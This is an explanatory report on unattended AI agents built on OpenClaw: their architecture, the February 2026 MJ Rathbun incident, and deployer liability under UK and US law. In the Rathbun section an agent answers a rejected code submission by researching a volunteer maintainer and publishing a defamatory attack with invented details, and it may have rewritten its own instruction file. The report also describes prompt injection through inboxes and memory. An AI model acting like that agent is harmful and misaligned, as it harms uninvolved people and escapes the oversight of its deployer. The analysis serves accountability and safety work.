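# Autonomous AI agents that run their own blogs, files and schedules: deployer responsibility and meaningful oversight

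## What an unattended agent consists of and who is involved

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions over many steps instead of only answering. A person can approve each step, but an unattended agent acts while nobody is watching or approving. It may run for weeks on its own machine, start work on a schedule, answer email, keep notes for later sessions, rewrite its own instructions and publish posts under its own account or its owner's. The deployer, which some sources call the owner or operator, is the person or organisation that starts the agent, gives it access and can shut it off.

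What other people can fairly expect of a deployer depends on how the agent is built, because each part is a place where somebody can see or change what the agent does, or neglect to. OpenClaw, a widely used kit for building such agents, is free software that people install on their own computers. Peter Steinberger began it as a weekend project in Austria and has since joined OpenAI. A non-profit foundation, which OpenClaw announced in mid-2026, now looks after the code. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe a working installation in detail in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six OpenClaw agents in February 2026 and had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them.

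### The parts

The model only produces text. By itself, it cannot open a file, send a message or keep anything from one call to the next. Shapira and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download.

The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, schedules and permissions. In OpenClaw, the core of the harness is a program called the gateway, which runs continuously on the deployer's machine. In rough outline, the gateway starts a turn by gathering the instruction files, the recent conversation and any new input, and sending it all to the model as one long text. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. The gateway runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model's output contains no tool request. Everything that has an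 effect outside the text therefore passes through the harness, so a limit set there holds regardless of what the model writes.

The agent's character and rules are stored in a folder of plain text files called the workspace. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md the persona, tone and boundaries, IDENTITY.md the name, and USER.md what the agent should know about the person it works for. In the version that Shapira and colleagues ran, the harness added these files to the model's context on every turn. Editing a paragraph of SOUL.md is enough to change how the agent behaves, without any retraining or programming.

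According to *Agent workspace*, a page of OpenClaw's current documentation, the harness by default truncates any instruction file longer than 20,000 characters and allows 60,000 for all the files together, so the model may not receive all of a long rulebook. If a required file is missing, the harness inserts a note saying so and keeps the agent running, even if that file contained its rules. The section of AGENTS.md that describes tools does not control which tools the agent has. A line such as "never send email" only asks the model to comply, so a deployer who needs an enforced limit can withhold the email password.

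The agent also keeps its memory in files, with a dated log for each day and a shorter file, MEMORY.md, for lasting facts and decisions. The documentation recommends that the agent read today's and yesterday's logs at the start of a session, and that MEMORY.md load only in the private main session so that its contents stay out of group chats. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness prompts the agent to save what matters before compressing the rest. In the installation that Shapira and colleagues studied, the agent could change all of these files, including its own operating instructions. Unless the deployer makes a file read-only, text the agent writes there in one session can therefore act as an instruction to it in a later one.

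The shell, a command line through which the agent can run programs, gives it most of its reach. Shapira and colleagues left it unrestricted and in some cases added administrator rights. Commands start in the workspace folder, but the documentation says this folder is "not a hard sandbox". A command that gives a full path can reach the rest of the machine unless the deployer turns on sandboxing, which confines the agent's tools to a closed-off area. OpenClaw stores passwords and transcripts in a separate folder, but on the same machine. Shapira and colleagues note that an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can by default access all local files, credentials and services, so they ran theirs on rented virtual machines.

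Each agent in the study had an email address and a login on Discord, a chat service, where it talked with its owner and others. It answered routine mail on its own and passed unusual messages to its owner. Setting up the email took a lot of human help. A blogging agent also needs a key to a publishing site, which lets it publish text files from somebody's disk.

### How it wakes without a human

Unlike a chatbot, which does nothing until its user types, OpenClaw has had two ways to start a turn with nobody there, the heartbeat and the cron job. The heartbeat is a regular wake-up. In the version studied, the gateway called the model every 30 minutes by default and prompted it to go through a checklist in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needed attention, the model replied with a fixed code word, which the harness hid from the deployer. Otherwise the agent might answer an email, run a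 script or message its owner. A cron job, named after the Unix scheduler, is a task set for a particular time or interval, such as a briefing at seven every morning.

Heartbeats and cron jobs also give the model different context. A heartbeat runs inside the main conversation and includes whatever has entered it, while a cron job can start in a fresh session and send its result to a chosen channel. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes the same distinction in Hermes Agent, a rival harness.

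OpenClaw has since merged the two, in a release documented in its *v2026.8.1*. Heartbeats became ordinary scheduled jobs under the name Automations, and the software stopped reading HEARTBEAT.md, so editing that file after the update has no effect. A new installation still comes with one periodic check set up, according to OpenClaw's *Automation*. Besides running on a schedule, jobs can now start when a command finishes, a certain word appears in a log, or an email arrives. OpenClaw ships the email trigger switched off and requires a list of approved senders, which is sensible because strangers could otherwise start jobs. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* explains that the agent can also create jobs itself, within whatever limits the deployer has set.

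Agents may do less on their own than their setup allows. Scheduled tasks in the study often failed to run, and humans started most of what the agents did. The researchers had expected an agent with a long goal to write itself a to-do list and work through it over successive heartbeats. Their agents very rarely did so and asked for detailed instructions instead, even when told to act autonomously. Bugs explain part of this, but even after the repairs, agents worked this way only where a human had spelled it out. On this evidence, unattended agents mostly do what somebody told them to do, though six agents over two weeks is a small sample, and newer models may well take more initiative.

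### One ordinary run

*The agent that writes its own diary* (Molina Soler, 2026) gives a complete example. Julio Molina Soler keeps a public log of his software projects. He has about ten hours a week for them and spends most of that time building rather than writing, so an OpenClaw agent on a small computer writes the log.

At 08:00 UTC every weekday, the scheduler starts a job with a detailed task description. The agent fetches the current copy of the log from GitHub, a site that stores code and text with their full history. It reads SOUL.md, USER.md and the recent memory files, picks an event from the past few days and writes a dated entry about it. It records the entry as a permanent change, called a commit, and uploads it to GitHub. Then it drafts a version for dev.to, a blogging site for programmers, and publishes it through the site's interface for software. Finally, it sends Molina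 Soler a Telegram message with the title, the link and a one-line summary.

Molina Soler gets the message after a post is published and can delete the post if the title looks wrong. The post describing this arrangement calls it "a lightweight review loop". The review is thin because the message contains only a title and a single line, and other people may have read the whole text by the time anyone opens the message. The agent also wrote the post describing the arrangement, including the assurance that Molina Soler reads the messages, and published it without review.

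According to the post, the agent may invent details that the memory files do not support, pad out a dull week, or drift in tone. In a technical diary this does little damage. The post recommends human approval for anything that amounts to a position, a commitment or a legal claim, but nothing in the mechanism enforces this. The same steps would publish an accusation against a named person. In February 2026 an agent published an attack on a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a Python plotting library. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, responded by asking people running OpenClaw not to let it do this.

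### Who is involved

Five parties are involved in a run like this one or affected by it. Shapira and colleagues distinguish the owner, the provider and the "non-owner", meaning anyone who deals with the agent without administrative authority over it. Assigning responsibility also requires considering the harness developer and the hosting platforms.

| Party | Example | What they can see | What they can change |
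|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Molina Soler | The files, settings, transcripts and accounts, if they look | Instructions, permissions and schedule; can stop the agent |
| Provider of the model | Anthropic | The text that reaches the model on its servers | The model's training and built-in restrictions; can cut off service |
| Harness developer | The OpenClaw Foundation | Its own code and the problems that users report | Features and default settings, with each new release |
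| Hosting platform | Fly.io for the machine, GitHub or dev.to for the posts | Activity on its own service | Can remove content or suspend an account or machine |
| Third party | A reader or correspondent | What the agent sends or publishes | No settings, though their messages may reach the model |

Only the deployer can see the whole system. A model provider may see a request to draft a blog post without knowing where the post ends up, and the blogging site's operator sees the post but not the instructions behind it. A reader may see only the post and an account name.

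One company can fill several of these roles, and some roles can be empty. Anthropic supplies the model, the harness and the machine for scheduled jobs in Claude Code, its coding product. The deployer chooses the prompt, the triggers, the code repositories, the network access and the connected services, and whatever the job does through those services appears under the deployer's name. Someone can also run OpenClaw with a downloaded model on a computer at home. In that case no provider receives the text, and only the deployer can stop the agent, since no provider or cloud host can switch it off. A publishing site can still close the agent's account.

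### The difference from a chatbot

An agent's mistake may be an email it has already sent, whereas a chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until a person acts on it. An agent also keeps information from one task to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, points out that most safety reasoning assumes a system that resets after each task, so that a clean prompt and permission for its actions are enough to make it safe. That reasoning fails once stored notes, passwords and schedules can authorise later actions. A saved credential, for example, may keep working long after the user meant it to lapse. Agents can also be open to strangers. A private chat normally has one user, but an agent with an inbox takes in text from anyone who knows the address, and the name displayed on a message does not prove who sent it.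 This allows prompt injection, in which somebody places text where the agent will read it in order to make it follow their instructions. These three differences compound, because a stranger's message can end up in a memory file and take effect weeks later, when a check of the current prompt would find nothing wrong.

### How common such agents are

The available figures count agents or their users, without separating out the agents that run unattended. OpenClaw's foundation wrote in mid-2026 of "4.5 million new claws being born every week", using "claw" to mean an agent. That is the developer's own number. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. Neither figure shows how many of those agents stayed active.

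OpenAI's figures for Codex, its agent for coding and office work, at least measure active use. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers. By mid-July the number had passed 8 million, according to 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. But that total also includes a new product, ChatGPT Work.

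Most of these people may well be watching their agents, but there are signs that they are watching less closely. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed Codex usage data in *The Shift to Agentic AI* and found that more than 10% of users run three or more agents at the same time at some point each week, which is more than one person is likely to follow step by step. The share of individual users who had delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The paper also reports that agents remained much less widely used than ChatGPT.

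Running an agent on a schedule no longer takes special skill. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives the example of a job that takes the top software bug at 2 a.m. every night, attempts a fix and opens a draft for review. Such jobs run on Anthropic's machines without approval prompts. Scheduled jobs can run at most once an hour, and there is a daily cap on runs. A new job includes all of the user's connected services unless the user removes them. Drew, in *Claude is Gaining on OpenClaw*, observed that Anthropic's agents now have many of the features that made OpenClaw a sensation. Microsoft has built its always-on agents, called Scout, on OpenClaw's code, and Nvidia distributes a package that installs OpenClaw with a secured environment to run it in. ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026), a short summary of an article by Theodor Dimache, lists comparable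 products from Google, Amazon and Meta as of October.

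## The MJ Rathbun case: an agent publishes an attack on a developer

The target of the February 2026 attack was Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib. People download the library about 130 million times a month, and anyone can propose a change to its code by opening a pull request on GitHub. A maintainer reads the request and either merges the change or closes the request. By early 2026, coding agents had made pull requests so easy to produce that volunteers struggled to review them all. Matplotlib therefore required every piece of new code to have a human behind it who could show that they understood it. Shambaugh described what happened next in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Most of what is known about the case comes from those posts and the agent's own blog, so the main source is the person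 who was attacked.

### Two hours in February

On 10 February an account named MJ Rathbun opened a pull request that replaced one array function with a faster one. *First Open Source Contribution*, a post on the agent's blog (Rathbun, 2026), describes a first attempt in which a script swapped all 52 uses of the function across 20 files and broke the project's automated tests almost at once. The post reads like an ordinary work diary, with a heading for what went wrong.

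The agent then cut the change down to three places where the swap was safe and measured a drop from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%. Shambaugh closed the request anyway, saying that the issue was for human contributors. It was a "good first issue", a small job that maintainers set aside so that newcomers can learn how the project works. Shambaugh later wrote in a post that he had spent longer describing and benchmarking this one than fixing it himself would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the speedup depended too much on the machine to be worth having, so they would not have merged the code from anyone.

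*Two Hours of War*, a second post by Rathbun (2026), lists what the agent did after the rejection, including the commands it ran. It used GitHub's command-line tool to fetch Shambaugh's profile and his past work on matplotlib. It found at least seven of his performance changes that the project had accepted, and compared one of them, a 25% speedup, with its own 36% speedup. It then wrote a post accusing him of hypocrisy and uploaded it to its website. It commented on the closed request, addressing Shambaugh by username and linking to the post. The link was broken, so the agent deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. By its own account, all of this took two hours, counting from when it submitted the code.

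The agent carried out the attack using only the access it already had for its normal work. It read public records, committed a file and left a comment, as it did when fixing bugs. A deployer who lets an agent blog and comment on GitHub has therefore given it all the access it needs to publish such an attack.

The post, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", was about 1,100 words long. It claimed that Shambaugh had closed the request because a capable AI threatened his sense of his own value, and that he was guarding a "little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, it also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet. The follow-up post listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons learned. The next steps it listed were to watch whether Shambaugh responded, perhaps appeal to the other maintainers, and document further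 incidents in support of rights for AI contributors.

Shambaugh replied on the pull request, explaining the policy, and held off on the ban that a personal attack would normally bring. The agent then published an apology, but the attack stayed online. Willison noted at the time that the agent seemed to be continuing its activity across other projects and blogging about it.

Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack drafting his own account, hoping to get the facts out before the accusation spread. He thinks he was unusually well placed to respond because he knew how OpenClaw worked, recognised the author as an agent, and had already removed his personal details from data brokers. His impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw still sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post rather than to his reply or the full discussion. This suggests that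 the apology did little to undo the effect of the first post.

Ars Technica, a technology news site, then added a second set of falsehoods by running a story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. His blog blocks AI tools, and he guesses that a chatbot that could not read the page made them up. The site withdrew the story and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. It later fired its senior AI reporter, according to the OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026).

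### What the deployer had chosen

The deployer came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh published parts of their statement, along with the agent's full instruction file, in the last of his four posts on The Shamblog. The deployer called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They did not explain why they had left the agent running after the attack.

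The agent ran on OpenClaw in a sandboxed virtual machine and had its own accounts, which kept the deployer's personal data out of its reach. The deployer also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. These precautions all protected the deployer, but the sandbox did not protect the people whose projects the agent visited, because the agent reached them through GitHub and its blog, which it was meant to use.

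The agent's job was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The deployer told it to create cron jobs for almost everything and to manage them itself. These covered checking for mentions of its name, finding new projects, submitting code and answering comments. The deployer also told it to build a website and "blog frequently" about its work, including its dealings with people on GitHub.

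The blog was a convenience for the deployer, who wanted to read there what the agent was doing instead of getting messages from it. In effect, the public blog was also the deployer's monitoring system, so strangers could read anything alarming as early as the deployer could. Molina Soler's arrangement provides little oversight, but it does at least send him a message for every post.

The Rathbun agent did sometimes message its deployer. When it reported a comment or a mention on GitHub, the deployer usually answered along the lines of "you respond, dont ask me". Other instructions were as short: "any blog updates?" or "respond how you want". The setup therefore already gave the deployer a chance to step into disputes, but they got used to not taking it. By their own account, they neither ordered the attack nor read it before the agent published it. When the agent told them that the post had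 been badly received, they replied only that it should act more professionally.

### The instruction file

The agent's SOUL.md is about a page of plain English. Near the top, it describes the model as "a scientific programming God". It also calls for strong opinions, bluntness, and support for free speech under the US constitution. A paragraph headed "Don't stand down" instructs the model not to let humans or other AIs bully or intimidate it, and to push back when necessary.

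The only rule to the contrary forbids being an asshole and leaking private things, then calls everything else "fair game". The file contains no instruction about naming people, making accusations or checking facts. The attack arguably broke the rule, but several other rules conflicted with it, and nothing in the harness enforced it.

Much of the file follows the default that OpenClaw shipped at the time, which already encouraged the agent to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help. The default contained the line "You're becoming someone" where Rathbun's version has the line about a god. Shambaugh found no sign of a jailbreak (a trick for getting a model past its safety training), and he considers the file remarkable mainly for how ordinary it is. That should worry other deployers, because someone reviewing this file before launch would probably have seen a cocky, slightly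 silly persona and approved it.

The deployer could not say when "Don't stand down" and the line on free speech were added to SOUL.md or reached their final wording. Both the default file and Rathbun's version contained an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file as it learned who it was. The agent had also spent time early on at Moltbook, taking in other agents' posts. SOUL.md included an instruction to tell the user about any change, but this was again only a request. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history but received only one version.

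### Did the agent act alone?

Public timestamps offer the best evidence that does not depend on the deployer's word. Robert Lehmann showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's activity from GitHub, and Shambaugh assembled a fuller record. The Shamblog reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch, which also included the original code request and the apology.

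Software was almost certainly running the account, since no person works at an even pace for 59 hours without sleep. It is harder to tell from this record whether a person told the software to attack, because the deployer could have sent the agent a private message at any point in those hours without leaving a trace on GitHub. Shambaugh also analyzed the activity by time of day, but much of it consisted of replies to other people's comments, so the pattern mostly reflected when American users were awake.

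Once he had the deployer's statement, Shambaugh put odds on three explanations. They are his personal judgement and not the output of any calculation.

He puts the probability at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval. Besides the timestamps, he notes that the research and two posts of about a thousand words each came faster than a person could have managed by hand. The posts have the usual marks of AI prose and contain obvious fabrications, while the deployer's statement rambles and has spelling mistakes. Even the apostrophes differ, curly in the deployer's text and straight in the agent's. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if a troll had been directing it. The attack stayed up after the apology, which suggests that nobody was controlling the agent.

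Some of the evidence on this side is weaker. The agent wrote in a GitHub comment that its guidance to stop arguing with maintainers came only after the matplotlib incident. Around the same time it claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh gives the comment little weight. The deployer's denial is some evidence, but a deployer who had ordered the attack would have had good reason to write the same thing, since carelessness is easier to admit than malice.

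Within the 75%, Shambaugh considers two ways the instruction file could have been written. In the first, the deployer wrote the combative lines. Misspellings such as "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment" look human, and the deployer had an incentive to play down their part. In the second, the agent edited its own file until it became belligerent, which would explain why many of the lines read like AI writing and why the deployer could not say when they were added. He suspects that the deployer wrote several lines and the agent added to them. Either way, the file was on the deployer's machine, and they could have opened it at any time.

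Shambaugh puts the chance that the deployer directed the attack, or saw it coming and approved it, at 20%. The deployer is anonymous, nobody can verify their statement, and the published SOUL.md could be made up. The deployer could have instructed the agent at any time, and later showed that they could post to its blog themselves. They also had a possible financial motive, since somebody launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story becoming popular on Hacker News, a forum used by many programmers. Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists are more likely to have launched it. The deployer's statement, as he quotes it, includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Given the surrounding sentences, the deployer most likely left out a "not".

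Shambaugh gives the remaining 5% to the possibility that a human was posing as an agent. Nobody had seen an attack like this before, and he cites an early Tsinghua University study which estimated that humans pretending to be bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the 59 hours of steady activity.

Others were less sure that the agent had acted on its own. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw bot might do on its own, but added that it would be trivial to prompt a bot into it while staying in full control. Before the deployer came forward, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* said that the information online was not enough to distinguish an autonomous agent from a person pretending to be one. In a reader's comment on *Malicious AI* (2026), by the computer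 security writer Schneier, Daniel Feenberg objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. The deployer's statement does not answer that objection, because outsiders cannot verify it. Complete session transcripts might answer it, but Shambaugh had no logs beyond the activity on GitHub.

A commenter on Shambaugh's last post, signing as Évelyne, raised a different doubt, arguing that the attack was too far from the blog's usual tone and looked more like a person role-playing through the agent. The tone did change, since the diary entry of 10 February is placid. But between the two posts a maintainer had turned the agent away for being an AI, and that alone might explain the change in a model whose instructions told it to push back against bullying.

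Autonomous operation remains the most likely explanation, but the evidence supports a probability of at most about 75%. Shambaugh argues that whether the deployer ordered the attack matters less than people think. If the deployer did, anyone can now buy cheap harassment that is hard to trace, and if not, software attacked a person who stood in its way. The difference does matter when choosing controls. A deployer who wanted the attack would have approved it at any checkpoint, so reviewing posts before publication helps only if the deployer did not want it.

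### Since February

Shambaugh asked the deployer to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The account became inactive the day before his last post. Shambaugh calls the agent's post defamatory, but by December 2026 no lawsuit over the attack appears to have become public, and the deployer has apparently never given a name. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has filed his account of the attack (*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, 2026) under a title that includes "Allegedly".

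People still cite the case as an example. On 14 November, Matias (2026) linked to it in a social media post, asked whether anyone was collecting instances of agents used for harassment, and predicted that both deliberate and unintended harassment would become more common.

If the deployer's account is true, these were the decisions that mattered:

| The deployer's decision | The harm it allowed |
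|---|---|
| Gave the agent its own machine and accounts, with no named person attached | Shambaugh had nobody to contact who could take the post down |
| Rotated between several model providers | No provider could see the agent's conduct as a whole |
| Let the agent create and manage its own cron jobs | It kept working day and night with no point at which a person had to look |
| Used a public blog as the progress report | Strangers could read the attack as soon as the deployer could |
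| Answered its questions with "you respond, dont ask me" | Disputes with maintainers went back to the agent to handle alone |
| Gave it a combative instruction file that it could rewrite | A routine rejection met a persona primed to fight, and nobody could later date the lines responsible |
| Read nothing before publication | Invented claims about a named person went online unchecked |

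## Establishing who answers for the agent

The person who ran MJ Rathbun said they had neither ordered the attack on Shambaugh nor read it beforehand. Even if that is true, it does not make the agent legally responsible, because an AI agent is not a legal person. It cannot own money, owe a debt or be sued. Anyone who wants compensation has to find a person or company whose own conduct the law connects to the harm. Before launch, a deployer can ask whom the agent could harm, through what act, and which legal rule would make the deployer liable for that act.

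*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is the fullest recent account of these connections in English law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued it in July 2026. The paper does not bind any court, and it leaves out deliberate harm, data protection and the formation of contracts by AI. But so few cases about AI harm have reached the English courts that judges will probably consult it. US states share most of the basic principles, though the details differ.

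### From the software to a person

In law, an "agent" is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and whose authorised acts bind that principal. Software does not fit this doctrine because it is not a person, but courts can reach a similar result by treating what the software wrote as the deployer's own statement. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce expects courts to do this where a business presents a chatbot as speaking for it, for instance on its website. A Canadian tribunal did so in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

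It therefore matters how the deployer presents the agent. If an agent answers mail from a firm's address and signs with the firm's name, the firm will find it hard to deny responsibility for the replies. In the taskforce's view, someone who merely passes on text marked as AI output, knowing nothing about the subject, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. That helps only against a claim of misrepresentation. Defamation law has its own tests, and marking the text as AI output would have done little to help Shambaugh.

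An agent with a payment card can also commit its deployer to purchases. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that almost every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms.

Someone harmed by a stranger usually sues in negligence, and has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the taskforce considers a careless user of AI likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model usually will not be liable for uses that it could not foresee. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the passage most relevant to unattended agents, in which the taskforce thought it "highly likely" that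 the developer, the deployer or both would be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much depends on what the AI can do, how autonomous it is, and how much supervision it received or should have received.

The deployer sets most of those conditions before launch. What counts as foreseeable also changes over time. In January 2026 a deployer could plausibly have said that nobody expected a coding agent to look up a volunteer's history and publish an attack on him. That claim is much harder to make after February, so reasonable care now includes keeping up with published incidents.

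The law of negligence treats an agent differently from an employee. An employer must pay for the wrongs an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This vicarious liability requires another person who committed the wrong. Because software is not a person, the taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI. A deployer who took reasonable care may therefore owe nothing for an accident that an employer would have had to pay for if an employee had caused it. However, a company is still liable for an employee who carelessly sets up or uses an agent at work. Some duties also cannot be handed to anyone else, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable when an AI causes the harm, even if using the AI was not careless.

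Negligence law also offers no remedy to many people harmed by a blogging agent. English courts are reluctant to make defendants compensate strangers for purely financial loss, and they do not normally award damages for distress short of a psychiatric illness. A maintainer who loses a weekend to an agent's useless code submissions probably has no claim, even though the grievance is real.

Proving what caused the harm is easier than it may look. Normally the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness, which is difficult when several companies' software contributed and nobody can explain the output. The taskforce's final statement points to an existing alternative, which Mishcon de Reya describes. When several careless parties each contributed to one harm and no single contribution was enough to cause it, a court may accept that each "materially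 contributed".

Contracts mostly settle who bears a loss within the supply chain. A hobbyist who clicks "accept" on a model provider's standard terms has usually agreed to a cap on what the provider can owe, and free software licences typically disclaim any warranty. Large firms may be able to negotiate these terms. The terms do not bind Shambaugh or any other third party, who never agreed to them. A deployer who reads them before launch will know which losses it could pass on to a supplier, though most hobbyists will be able to pass on hardly any.

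Under the product liability rules in Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, consumers can claim for injury and some property damage from a defective product without proving fault. The taskforce thought that the Act probably excludes pure software, so it would cover a robot lawnmower but not OpenClaw. The Law Commission's *Product liability*, a consultation that opened on 8 October 2026, proposes counting software and AI systems as products however people obtain them, including by download. It also proposes compensation for destroyed data, and a presumption of defect where proof is exceptionally difficult. The consultation is open until 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to make final recommendations late that year, so legislation is some way off.

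### What UK regulators expect

Regulators can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission and the communications regulator Ofcom coordinate their work on digital matters through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The forum had already published a discussion paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, to start a debate rather than create rules. The paper nevertheless took a firm position on autonomy. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports that no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence, since an organisation's duty to comply with the law stays the same however autonomous the agent is.

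On 30 October 2026 the four regulators issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, meaning agents that companies offer to the public to act for them. On 16 November they sent ministers a letter setting out what they expect of firms bringing such agents to market (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore, a former government digital official, quotes the regulators' complaint in the letter that engagement by firms "has not been consistently early or open" (*Latest Agentic Score*, 2026). He adds that the government has published no comparable position on agents that use public services on someone's behalf.

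These documents are aimed mainly at companies that sell agents to consumers. The CMA's March guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), is more useful for a business that runs one because it covers daily practice. It states that a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. This does not contradict the taskforce, because consumer law puts the duty to treat customers fairly directly on the business, so nobody has to establish that the software itself committed a wrong. The comparison with an employee therefore works for misleading a customer but not for negligence towards a stranger. Breaches of consumer law can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and it may also have to compensate customers.

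The CMA wants businesses to address several matters before and after launching an agent. They should disclose to customers that the agent is an AI if knowing this would affect customers' decisions. They should also test whether the agent respects refund rights, or check that the supplier has done so. In the CMA's example of an agent running a marketing campaign, someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews the work, especially public statements. A shop whose agent blogs about its products is in almost the same position. If the agent fails to label paid endorsements, the business should correct its prompts or workflow quickly, and more quickly still if the output reaches many people.

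Consumer law applies to traders, so it does not cover a private person writing about a hobby. But affiliate links, paid endorsements or posts that bring in freelance work may turn a hobby blog into a business activity without the writer noticing.

Data protection law gives most duties to the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use personal data. SCL's *When AI Acts* warns that the controller becomes harder to identify when different organisations supply the model, the tools and the data. The controller of a self-run blogging agent is usually easier to identify, because the deployer chose the task and connected the sources. The law exempts purely personal or household activity, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2003 that a woman who put details of her fellow parish volunteers on a public web page could not rely on that exemption. British courts inherited the ruling. A hobbyist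 whose agent researches named people and writes about them online should assume that data protection law applies.

Some subjects have their own regulator. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, covers firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agents for financial services. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits and has given examples of good and poor practice. UK law already restricts who may promote investments in the course of business. If an investment newsletter sets an agent to write "about markets", the agent could break that restriction on its first day, so the legal check should cover the blog's topic as well as the technology.

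### The United States: existing law and no agent defence

California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, quotes Krell, the bill's author, calling it "a simple but powerful guardrail".

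California's ban on the autonomous AI defense is simple, but its effect is limited. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still allows defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The ban also creates no new ground for suing, so the claimant still needs one, such as the general duty of ordinary care, which an analysis for the California Legislature sets out as existing law. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right. If the Rathbun case came before a Californian court, the deployer could not argue in their defense that the agent had acted alone. They could still argue that nobody could have expected the attack, and the court would then look at the instruction file, the cron jobs and the replies of "you respond, dont ask me".

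The word "used" makes AB 316 unusually relevant to individuals. The law applies to them as it does to companies, and it has no exception for hobbyists or free software.

The clearest federal statement on agents comes from Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. He made it in conversation at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, not in a formal rule. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson also objected to describing agents as if they were people, because this can shield the company that caused the outcome. He wants the FTC to enforce existing law before anyone asks Congress for more.

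The remark carries some weight because Ferguson has been sceptical of AI enforcement. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC order against Rytr, whose customers could use its writing tool to make fake reviews. He argued that the agency should not penalise a developer because others might misuse a general tool, and the FTC withdrew the order after he became chair. The two positions are compatible because both place responsibility on whoever directs the tool, which is normally the deployer. However, the FTC's powers cover unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, so an unpaid hobby blog is an unlikely target.

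The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, but its officials do not all point to the same defendant. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that would make the companies that build the models liable, whereas under Ferguson's tool comparison it would be whoever gives the instructions. The courts will have to choose case by case, and some have started. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over the chatbot app Character.AI to go ahead, though the app was a finished consumer product, not a kit the user had assembled.

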